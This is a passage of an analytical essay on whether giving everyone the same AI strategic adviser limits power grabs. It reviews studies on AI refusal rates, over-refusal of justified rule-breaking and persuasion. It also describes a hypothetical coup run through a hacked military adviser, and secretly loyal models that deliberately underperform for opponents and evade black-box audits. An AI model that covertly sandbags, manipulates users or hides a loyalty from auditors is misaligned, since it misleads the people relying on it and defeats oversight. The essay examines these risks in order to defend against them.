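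The same paper argues that the balance matters most when a field approaches a limit on performance, because defenders can no longer count on having a better model. Kapoor and Narayanan think political forecasting is already close to that limit. If they are right, attackers and defenders will soon forecast equally well, and the outcome will depend on who can make better use of the same forecast.

Building better defensive tools doesn't solve the problem either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that work on defensive AI can also speed up attacks, and that how to steer the balance between the two remains an open question. An adviser that can list every weakness in the court's legal protection is useful both to the judges and to the party leader who wants to exploit those weaknesses.

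### Attackers may adopt it first

Defenders may take longer than attackers to use the same adviser. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) considers organizations that are slow to update their computer security. Attackers already have more weaknesses available than they can exploit, so AI could increase the number of attacks just by doing more of the work. Law may be similar, since a country's old statutes probably contain more loopholes than its lawyers have had time to look for.

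*Agentic Inequality* (2025) distinguishes formal access to AI from effective use of it. Someone with access to a model may still lack a working agent, which also needs good software around the model. In 2025 that software was new and complex, and only a few providers had it. Some organizations also choose not to use AI agents for ethical or practical reasons. A court might decide that it can't put confidential papers into a company's system, while the leader's campaign manager is willing to do so.

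Forethought expects governments, companies and other organizations to be the main early users of its proposed tools, because getting the most out of them may take a lot of time and computing power. But somebody in an organization has to risk their reputation by arguing for a new tool, which a fraudster doesn't have to do, and staff may then ignore it, as the unused Copilot licenses in the US House suggest.

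Forethought warns that if more computing power keeps producing better advice, the rich could get richer by outmaneuvering or manipulating everyone else. Suppose both sides have the same model, but the government's larger budget makes the government twice as effective, while the opposition becomes only 1.5 times as effective. With 60% of the resources, the government would win about 67% of the time. Sharing the model would have removed only about half of the advantage that the government got from exclusive access.

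### Who gains most from the same advice?

Workplace experiments show that people can get very different results from the same AI, and in many of them the weakest workers gained most. *Verified, not generated* (2026) reviews several such results. An assistant trained on the conversations of successful customer support agents helped novices most because it passed on what the best agents did. In online sales, inexperienced agents gained nearly six times as much from AI as experienced ones. ChatGPT also narrowed the gap between strong and weak writers.

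*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports on a survey of customer service agents at Alibaba, taken five months after an experiment with an AI assistant. The assistant was rated helpful by 71.2% of the low performers and 62.4% of the high performers, though the survey recorded opinions rather than measured gains. About half of the 35 high performers who added a comment had concerns about accuracy, so high performers may have been better at noticing the assistant's mistakes.

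Running a business resembles politics more than customer service does. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues followed 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs for five months and gave a randomly chosen group of them an AI business adviser based on GPT-4. The published version found no clear average effect on revenue or profit. But the AI made entrepreneurs who had been doing badly do nearly 10% worse, and it may have helped those who had been doing well to gain more than 15%.

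The difference seems to have come from which suggestions the entrepreneurs followed. According to *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026), a review of the field, the stronger ones more often acted on advice specific to their business, while the weaker ones more often followed generic recommendations. The stronger ones did not appear to ask better questions or get better answers.

If we treat these results as changes in skill, the stronger side becomes 1.15 times as effective and the weaker one 0.9 times. Two sides with equal resources would then have 56% and 44% chances of winning, even though both had the same adviser. This is only an illustration, because revenue isn't political skill and GPT-4 is an old model.

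*Verified, not generated* offers an explanation for both kinds of result. AI narrows gaps when it supplies expertise that weaker users lack, or when its output is reliably good. It widens gaps or does harm when users have to judge what to accept. In one study of consultants, AI narrowed the gaps on tasks it could do well, but on a task beyond its ability, consultants who used it were less likely to get the right answer than those who didn't. Another review, *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), similarly concludes that less-skilled people gain most on well-defined tasks, while skilled people tend to gain more as tasks become complex and open-ended.

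Strategic advice is extremely open-ended work, so with today's models, wide access would probably help a well-run governing party more than a disorganized opposition. It would also help experienced fraudsters and plotters more than beginners, which limits how far wide access multiplies the danger.

Both limits would weaken if the advice became so reliable that anyone could follow it without judging it. A tiny party could then defend itself as well as its resources allowed, and a beginner could plot as well as an expert. A superhuman adviser might cancel more of the leader's advantage than today's models can, but it might also create more capable plotters.

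Training can help weaker defenders in the meantime. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, randomly assigned people to study a technical subject with either AI or ordinary materials. The benefit of AI depended on how well people could get useful answers out of the model, filter them and check them. People with little of this skill gained little or did worse. Grades and prior knowledge did not predict who gained. Giving participants a conceptual map of the subject made their results more equal. A parliament could give new members a similar guide that includes the checks they should make before acting on an AI's plan.

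### Will the models refuse to help?

Developers could try to keep the benefits of wide access by training models to refuse harmful plans. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested how often 24 American and Chinese models refuse to help people change who holds power. In each of its 576 requests, the user wanted to gain power without taking it from anyone, to reduce someone else's power, or to gain power at someone else's expense. The paper calls requests of the third kind power grabs.

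On average, the models refused 23.6% of requests for help with a power grab. They refused 13.8% of requests to take power from an individual and 41.3% of requests to take it from a whole society, so they helped with most of even the most alarming requests. However, the requests mentioned no illegal methods, and many honest politicians want to take power from someone else, so a model that refused every such request would refuse to help the opposition win an election.

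Refusal rates also varied by model, from about 1% to about 35% across all the requests, including some that had nothing to do with power. A plotter who gets a refusal from one model can therefore try another. Martorell and colleagues sent each request only once, with the models' reasoning switched off, so a persistent user might get more help. In a preliminary test on eight models, switching reasoning on made refusals less common.

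The models showed little sign of favoring people who already had power. The user's standing made no detectable difference for any of the three kinds of request separately, but when Martorell and colleagues combined them, the models refused powerful users somewhat more often. The models were also less likely to help users who said they were AI agents, although an agent could claim to be human.

Refusals can also hurt the people resisting a power grab. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) asked models for help getting around rules that arguably didn't deserve obedience because an illegitimate authority had imposed them, they were deeply unjust or absurd, or the case was a justified exception. The models refused 75.4% of 14,650 such requests, even when helping posed no separate safety risk. They engaged with the reason for disobeying in 57.5% of cases, but this didn't make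 them willing to help.

This could give the party leader an advantage that equal access wouldn't remove. A leader with a majority can change the rules legally, and asking how to lower the judges' retirement age sounds harmless. If the new law also forbids the dismissed judges to meet or publish their opinions, the same model might help the leader write it but refuse to help the judges defy it. The two studies used different requests, so their rates aren't directly comparable, but together they suggest that training models to refuse more often wouldn't reliably protect a constitution.

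### How much should the danger count against sharing?

Forethought judged in 2025 that sharing strategic capabilities widely was unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The best argument against relying on that judgment comes from Forethought's own later work on strategic tools. There, Forethought concedes that bad actors might gain as much from the tools as the rest of society does, or more, and that the tools could help people plan selfish or illegal schemes. Its best guess is still that developing them would do more good than harm, but it considers this judgment worth revisiting.

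The two positions are compatible, because a great many schemes can do serious harm without causing a catastrophe. For advice alone, Forethought's original judgment seems right. A plotter with a brilliant plan still needs other people to cooperate or fail to react, and with wide access those people can get good advice too. That judgment is less certain if the same model also supplies weapons or hacking skills, since one attacker might do enormous damage before anyone could respond. It also applies poorly to countries with only a few weak checks on power, where twenty well-advised plotters could be more dangerous than one.

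Giving the adviser only to trusted stakeholders would avoid some of this. Suppose the leader's main rivals and overseers get access, and only four people with access ever try to capture the state, each with a 2% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is then about 8%, compared with 20% for exclusive access and 33% for wide access. Fraudsters and violent groups would have only weaker models. But other challengers would also be denied the adviser, and the estimate holds only if the leader doesn't choose who gets access.

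A developer can also start with a restricted group and widen access once courts and parliaments have learned to use the adviser, but it can't withdraw a model's weights after publishing them. This favors a short delay before publishing the weights of a much better adviser, though a long delay would recreate the adviser gap.

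## What if everyone relies on the same adviser?

Suppose the opposition gets the same AI adviser as the party leader, with the same computing budget. Both sides then depend on the company that runs it. If the company's chief executive favors the leader, the opposition could get slightly worse advice about the court and never find out. Wide access keeps any one side from having the only good adviser, but it can let one company influence every side.

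A shared adviser can also mislead people by accident. If it wrongly predicts that the coalition partner will accept the pension bill, the leader and the opposition will both be surprised. Such a mistake doesn't necessarily favor anyone, and it can happen even when the company that runs the adviser is honest.

### One message to every officer

Forethought describes a coup in a military that still has human soldiers but relies heavily on AI for strategic advice. Several companies offer advisers, and most personnel use the same one because it is the best. During a confrontation with a foreign power, some senior officials become convinced that the civilian government will do lasting damage to national security. A few who are cleared to use the most advanced hacking tools break into the advice system. They use it to tell everyone in the military at once that a coup has broad support and is a fait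 accompli. The plotters occupy key government buildings and set up an interim government, and nobody seriously resists.

An adviser that every officer relies on could help a coup succeed by convincing each of them that few others will resist, without persuading anyone that the coup is right. Forethought notes that coups often succeed by seeming inevitable. Suppose there are 100 commanders, and each will resist only if at least 30 others do. If they all expect 60 others to resist, they all resist and the coup fails. If the adviser falsely convinces them that only 10 others will, none of them resists, and the coup succeeds because they believed the report.

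The lie only has to last for a few hours, but it is easy to check. One commander can phone another, and a few calls might be enough to start the resistance. The plotters would probably have to disrupt ordinary communications too, or act before anyone called. Officers might also distrust an adviser that suddenly reported on a coup when they had asked about fuel supplies.

Armies have begun to share AI systems, though for more routine work. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform meant for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Google's Gemini was the only leading model on it until ChatGPT and Grok arrived almost nine months later, on August 31, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). The platform had 1.5 million daily users by June, according to *The Pentagon's AI platform went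 from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026), and more than 2 million people used it in one week in September, according to *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026). All three models are cleared for sensitive but unclassified material, and the Pentagon expects people to use ChatGPT mainly for documents on planning, policy, logistics and administration. An officer who uses a chatbot for administrative work won't necessarily believe what it says about a coup, but Forethought's scenario needs a system that nearly everyone consults, and the Pentagon came close to having one within months.

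### Slightly worse advice for everyone else

A false report of a coup works only once. An owner who wanted a lasting advantage could instead use a system with a secret loyalty. Forethought expects such a system to use its full ability for its owner, while deliberately underperforming for others or misleading the owner's opponents. The owner would then have exclusive access to the best advice even though everyone used the same product.

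Suppose the leader secretly controls the adviser, and the opposition's version makes the opposition 10% less effective. If the two sides have equal resources, the contest formula gives the leader a chance of

1 / (1 + 0.9) ≈ 53%

in each dispute instead of 50%. Over 1,001 equally important and independent disputes, the leader has about a 95% chance of winning the majority. The opposition could hardly detect this by counting its defeats. It would need the results of about 2,800 disputes to have an 80% chance of finding the difference at the usual 5% significance level. People in Project Deal who had the weaker agent didn't seem to notice either, and nobody was trying to hide anything from them.

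Forethought thinks an executive at a leading AI company is most likely to plant a secret loyalty, but a government official, a senior employee or a foreign power might also do it. In 2025 it judged that planting one in a prominent model unnoticed would be very difficult, because the work still took many people. That safeguard would weaken if AI replaced those people.

### Do people notice when AI steers them?

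Experiments have tested whether a model with a hidden aim can change what people choose, and the clearest results come from studies of shopping. Nobody has tested whether a party with a biased adviser loses more political fights.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to pick a book from a real catalog. The researchers had randomly chosen a fifth of the books to be sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked to one of five leading models. Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and which books they thought the system had promoted. The detection score is the share of the books a participant named that really were sponsored, and it is zero for anyone who noticed no bias.

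| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that ranked them high | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People chose sponsored books nearly three times as often with the persuasive chatbot as with the search page. The chatbot's rate was 61.2% without labels and 55.5% with them, a difference that could be chance. Hiding the persuasion made it weaker, so an owner would have to give up some influence to avoid detection. Still, people using the chatbot that hid its persuasion chose sponsored books almost twice as often as those using the search page, and only 14.6% of them reported any bias. The five models were about equally persuasive.

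A reader loses very little by picking the wrong novel. Salvi and colleagues also chose the sponsored books at random, so those books were no worse than the others on average, and people had little reason to resist. A legislator whose career depends on a vote would probably ask more people for advice.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine Google DeepMind studies on more serious subjects, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, which was secretly instructed to argue for one option. Others read cards that favored one option. On public policy, the model was more likely than the cards to strengthen people's views and make them more willing to sign a petition, but the studies found no clear effect on donations.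 The results for supplements were mixed, and in one condition the model strengthened people's beliefs less often than the cards did. Results in India also differed from those in the other two countries, so a test in one country may not predict what happens in another.

One version of the model was told to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to guilt and fear. In the policy studies, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one of these tactics, compared with 8.8% for the version with only the secret goal, but it wasn't detectably better at changing people's minds. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) reported a similar result a year earlier. People facing emotional decisions shifted toward a harmful option in 42.3% of cases after talking to a manipulative agent, and in 12.8% after talking to a neutral one. Adding a set of manipulation strategies to the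 manipulative agent made it no more effective, at 41.5%. An owner may therefore need to give the model only a goal.

### When other people can predict the adviser

Someone who doesn't control a popular AI adviser can still take advantage of it by asking it the same question as its users and planning around the answer. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models an adviser whose client may also consult a personal AI.

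Suppose a lobbyist for the leader wants a legislator to believe that her party will lose 10 seats if it blocks the pension bill. Her own guess is 10, but her AI's estimate would be 4. She averages her guess, the lobbyist's figure and, if she asks for it, the AI's estimate. If she never asks, the lobbyist can say 10. If she always asks, the lobbyist can say 16, and the average of 10, 16 and 4 is still 10, so consulting the AI does not protect her.

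If she asks half the time, the lobbyist has to choose one figure without knowing whether she will. The best choice is about 11.8, which leaves her at 10.9 if she doesn't ask and 8.6 if she does. In general, let *m* be the client's first guess, *r* the belief the adviser wants the client to end up with, and *S* the AI's answer. The client gives the adviser *a* times as much weight as the first guess, and gives the AI *b* times as much. The adviser's best recommendation is

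*A* = *r* + (*r* − *m*)/*a* + Δ(*r* − *S*).

The last term offsets the AI's influence. Δ grows with the chance *p* that the client consults the AI, from zero if the client never does to *b*/*a* if the client always does. If *t* = *b*/(1 + *a*), the adviser's average squared miss is

*L* = *p*(1 − *p*)*t*²(*r* − *S*)² / [(1 − *p*)(1 + *t*)² + *p*].

The miss is zero when *p* is 0 or 1, and largest when *p* = 1 − 1/(*t* + 2). For the legislator, *t* is 0.5, so the lobbyist does worst when she consults the AI 60% of the time. The lobbyist also does worse if the AI's answer is hard to predict, for example because it draws on her private notes. A standard model that gives everyone the same answer protects her less.

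The model assumes the client never suspects the adviser of exaggerating. A real legislator who heard 16 from a lobbyist and 4 from her AI might stop listening to the lobbyist. The adviser's aim also need not be selfish, since *r* could be the truth and the AI wrong.

Liu and Sinchaisri also had 69 people forecast things like the number of applications for a city grant, as part of a university course assignment. They saw prepared figures labeled as advice from the city's AI and from a personal AI. On average, their final forecasts gave a weight of 0.35 to their own first guess, 0.37 to the city's AI and 0.28 to the personal AI. When the city's figure was set to cancel the personal AI's error, the average error fell from 30.3 to 24.9, but the difference could be due to chance. The experiment is stronger evidence that people combine their sources than that an adviser can exploit this.

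### Do rival models make the same mistakes?

Even if the leader and the opposition buy from different companies, they might get much the same advice. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, asked leading models about seven common business dilemmas. The models included GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, according to IBTimes UK's *CEOs Around the World Are Getting the Same Generic Advice From AI*. Whatever the company's situation, the models mostly advised it to make its product distinctive rather than sell it as a commodity, to use AI to help workers rather than replace them, and to favor the long term.

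Human consultants also follow fashions, and the researchers compared the models to a junior consultant or someone fresh out of business school, according to Fortune (2026). But if every firm in an industry is advised to be distinctive, a firm that sells a cheap standard product may have few competitors, and a firm that knows about this shared blind spot is best placed to take advantage of it.

Tests with right and wrong answers can measure the similarity more exactly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models on two public collections of test results. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time in one collection and 60% in the other, at least about double the paper's baselines. More accurate models made more similar errors, so the similarity may grow as models improve. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*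 (2026) tested models on Colombian law, and those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, whereas Spiro gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If *n* equally good forecasters have errors with correlation *ρ*, averaging their forecasts shrinks the typical error to

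√(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*)

of what it was. Averaging three models with a correlation of 0.77 removes only about 8% of the error. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 would remove about 32%.

The figure of 0.77 probably overstates how similar the models' judgments are. Spiro measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome (0 or 1), so bad luck counts as a shared error. Two forecasters who both correctly gave every coin toss a 50% chance of heads would have perfectly correlated errors. But luck doesn't easily explain why all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The models are also old and answered without searching for news.

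Spiro found no clear sign that human forecasters on Metaculus had started to repeat the models' errors after ChatGPT appeared, though the study could easily have missed a small effect. Metaculus forecasters are unusually skilled, and party staff in a hurry might copy the models more.

A shared error doesn't systematically help one side, as a secret loyalty would. If the leader and the opposition both wrongly expect the coalition partner to back down, the leader may lose a vote and the opposition may waste a campaign. The partner, which knows its own plans, gains most. A shared error can still increase one person's power if that person discovers it first, and the company that runs the model has the best chance of discovering it.

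### Using several providers

Independent providers are the most direct protection against a biased adviser. Competing companies have little reason to favor the same politician, so the opposition could ask three companies' AIs about the pension bill and investigate if one gave strangely bad advice. Forethought recommends that armies use AI from several independent developers to design military systems, partly so that a secret loyalty in one developer's AI can't spread through all of them. It warns that having several suppliers offers little protection if they all built their products with the same company's AI. A government might also pressure every provider at once.

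Having several providers does less to prevent shared errors. In the Colombian test, at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote among them was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. A party could still use disagreement among the models as a sign that a person should look more closely. Buyers could also choose models that rarely fail together, using the measure in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), which is how often two models give the same wrong answer when at least one of them is wrong.

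People may not bother with a second adviser. In part of Liu and Sinchaisri's experiment, participants could see the personal AI's advice only if they typed a short code within a time limit of ten seconds or less. Over ten rounds, 20 of the 69 never got the advice and only three got it every time, though some who missed it had tried and run out of time. Forethought's officers also had several providers to choose from and still mostly used the same one. A parliament would probably have to show its members a second opinion automatically and pay for both advisers.

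Politics can also reduce the number of providers. The Pentagon had planned to include Claude on GenAI.mil, but Anthropic wanted the contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and use in connection with lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on using the models for any lawful purpose. It designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and ordered its staff to remove the company's products from national security systems. Vincent reports that a federal judge ruled against the government in late August, calling its actions "illegal and baseless". A Pentagon official said the department wanted to avoid depending on one vendor. Yet it excluded the company that asked for stricter rules, so a government that wants both strict rules and many providers may have to accept terms it dislikes.

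### Published rules and outside audits

Forethought wants developers to publish each model's spec and how well the model follows it. If the spec promises equal help for every party, an opposition that catches the adviser breaking that promise has grounds to complain. But a secretly loyal model would have the same spec as an honest one. The results with "Sponsored" labels also suggest that people can follow advice even when they know about a bias. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) studies a more active warning, an interface that points out manipulation during the conversation.

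Auditors could look for favoritism by asking the same question on behalf of the government and the opposition and comparing the answers. This would catch a crude bias, but a model secretly loyal to one side might answer fairly whenever it detected a test. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that testing a model from the outside mostly missed a planted loyalty, while checking the training data caught it. Akbulut and colleagues found that the frequency of manipulative phrases was a poor guide to how much people changed their minds, so counting those phrases wouldn't be enough either.

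Forethought therefore proposes giving auditors access to the model's internals, its training data, and the training code and its change history. Companies may refuse, since this would expose their most valuable secrets. In that case, Forethought suggests that internal teams do the deeper checks and outsiders do what they can, but the company would then largely be auditing itself. The auditors may also have weaker AI than the company.

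Even a full audit of training could miss bias that comes from a model's instructions. Salvi et al. and Akbulut et al. steered ordinary models with instructions alone. Auditors would also have to check the instructions the company gives the model for each group of users, and keep checking after release. Forethought suggests taking a digital fingerprint of the finished model and regularly comparing it with the model in use. This would detect changes to the model itself, such as those made by hackers, but not changes to its instructions.

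AI could do much of this work. *Rapid fire governance* proposes that several independently built AI systems audit one another, so that the others can detect a corrupt one. Someone has to vouch for the first auditors, and Fisher argues that this must happen while people still build the models and can report wrongdoing. The scheme fails if all the auditors fail at once, which is more likely if different companies' models tend to make the same mistakes.

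### Running your own copy

A party that runs an open-weight model on its own computers doesn't have to trust a company not to interfere with the adviser. Nobody outside can change the model's instructions, read the party's questions or switch the model off. This protects against tampering after release better than any audit of somebody else's service.

The party would have to accept an adviser several months behind the best closed models and hire people to run it securely. It also can't tell from the weights alone whether the developer built in a loyalty. If the training data and methods were public too, as Fisher wants, outsiders could inspect how the developer made the model. Few parties could do this themselves, so the rest would have to rely on researchers who could. If most parties then chose the same free model, they would also share its mistakes, and anyone could download a copy to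 look for them.
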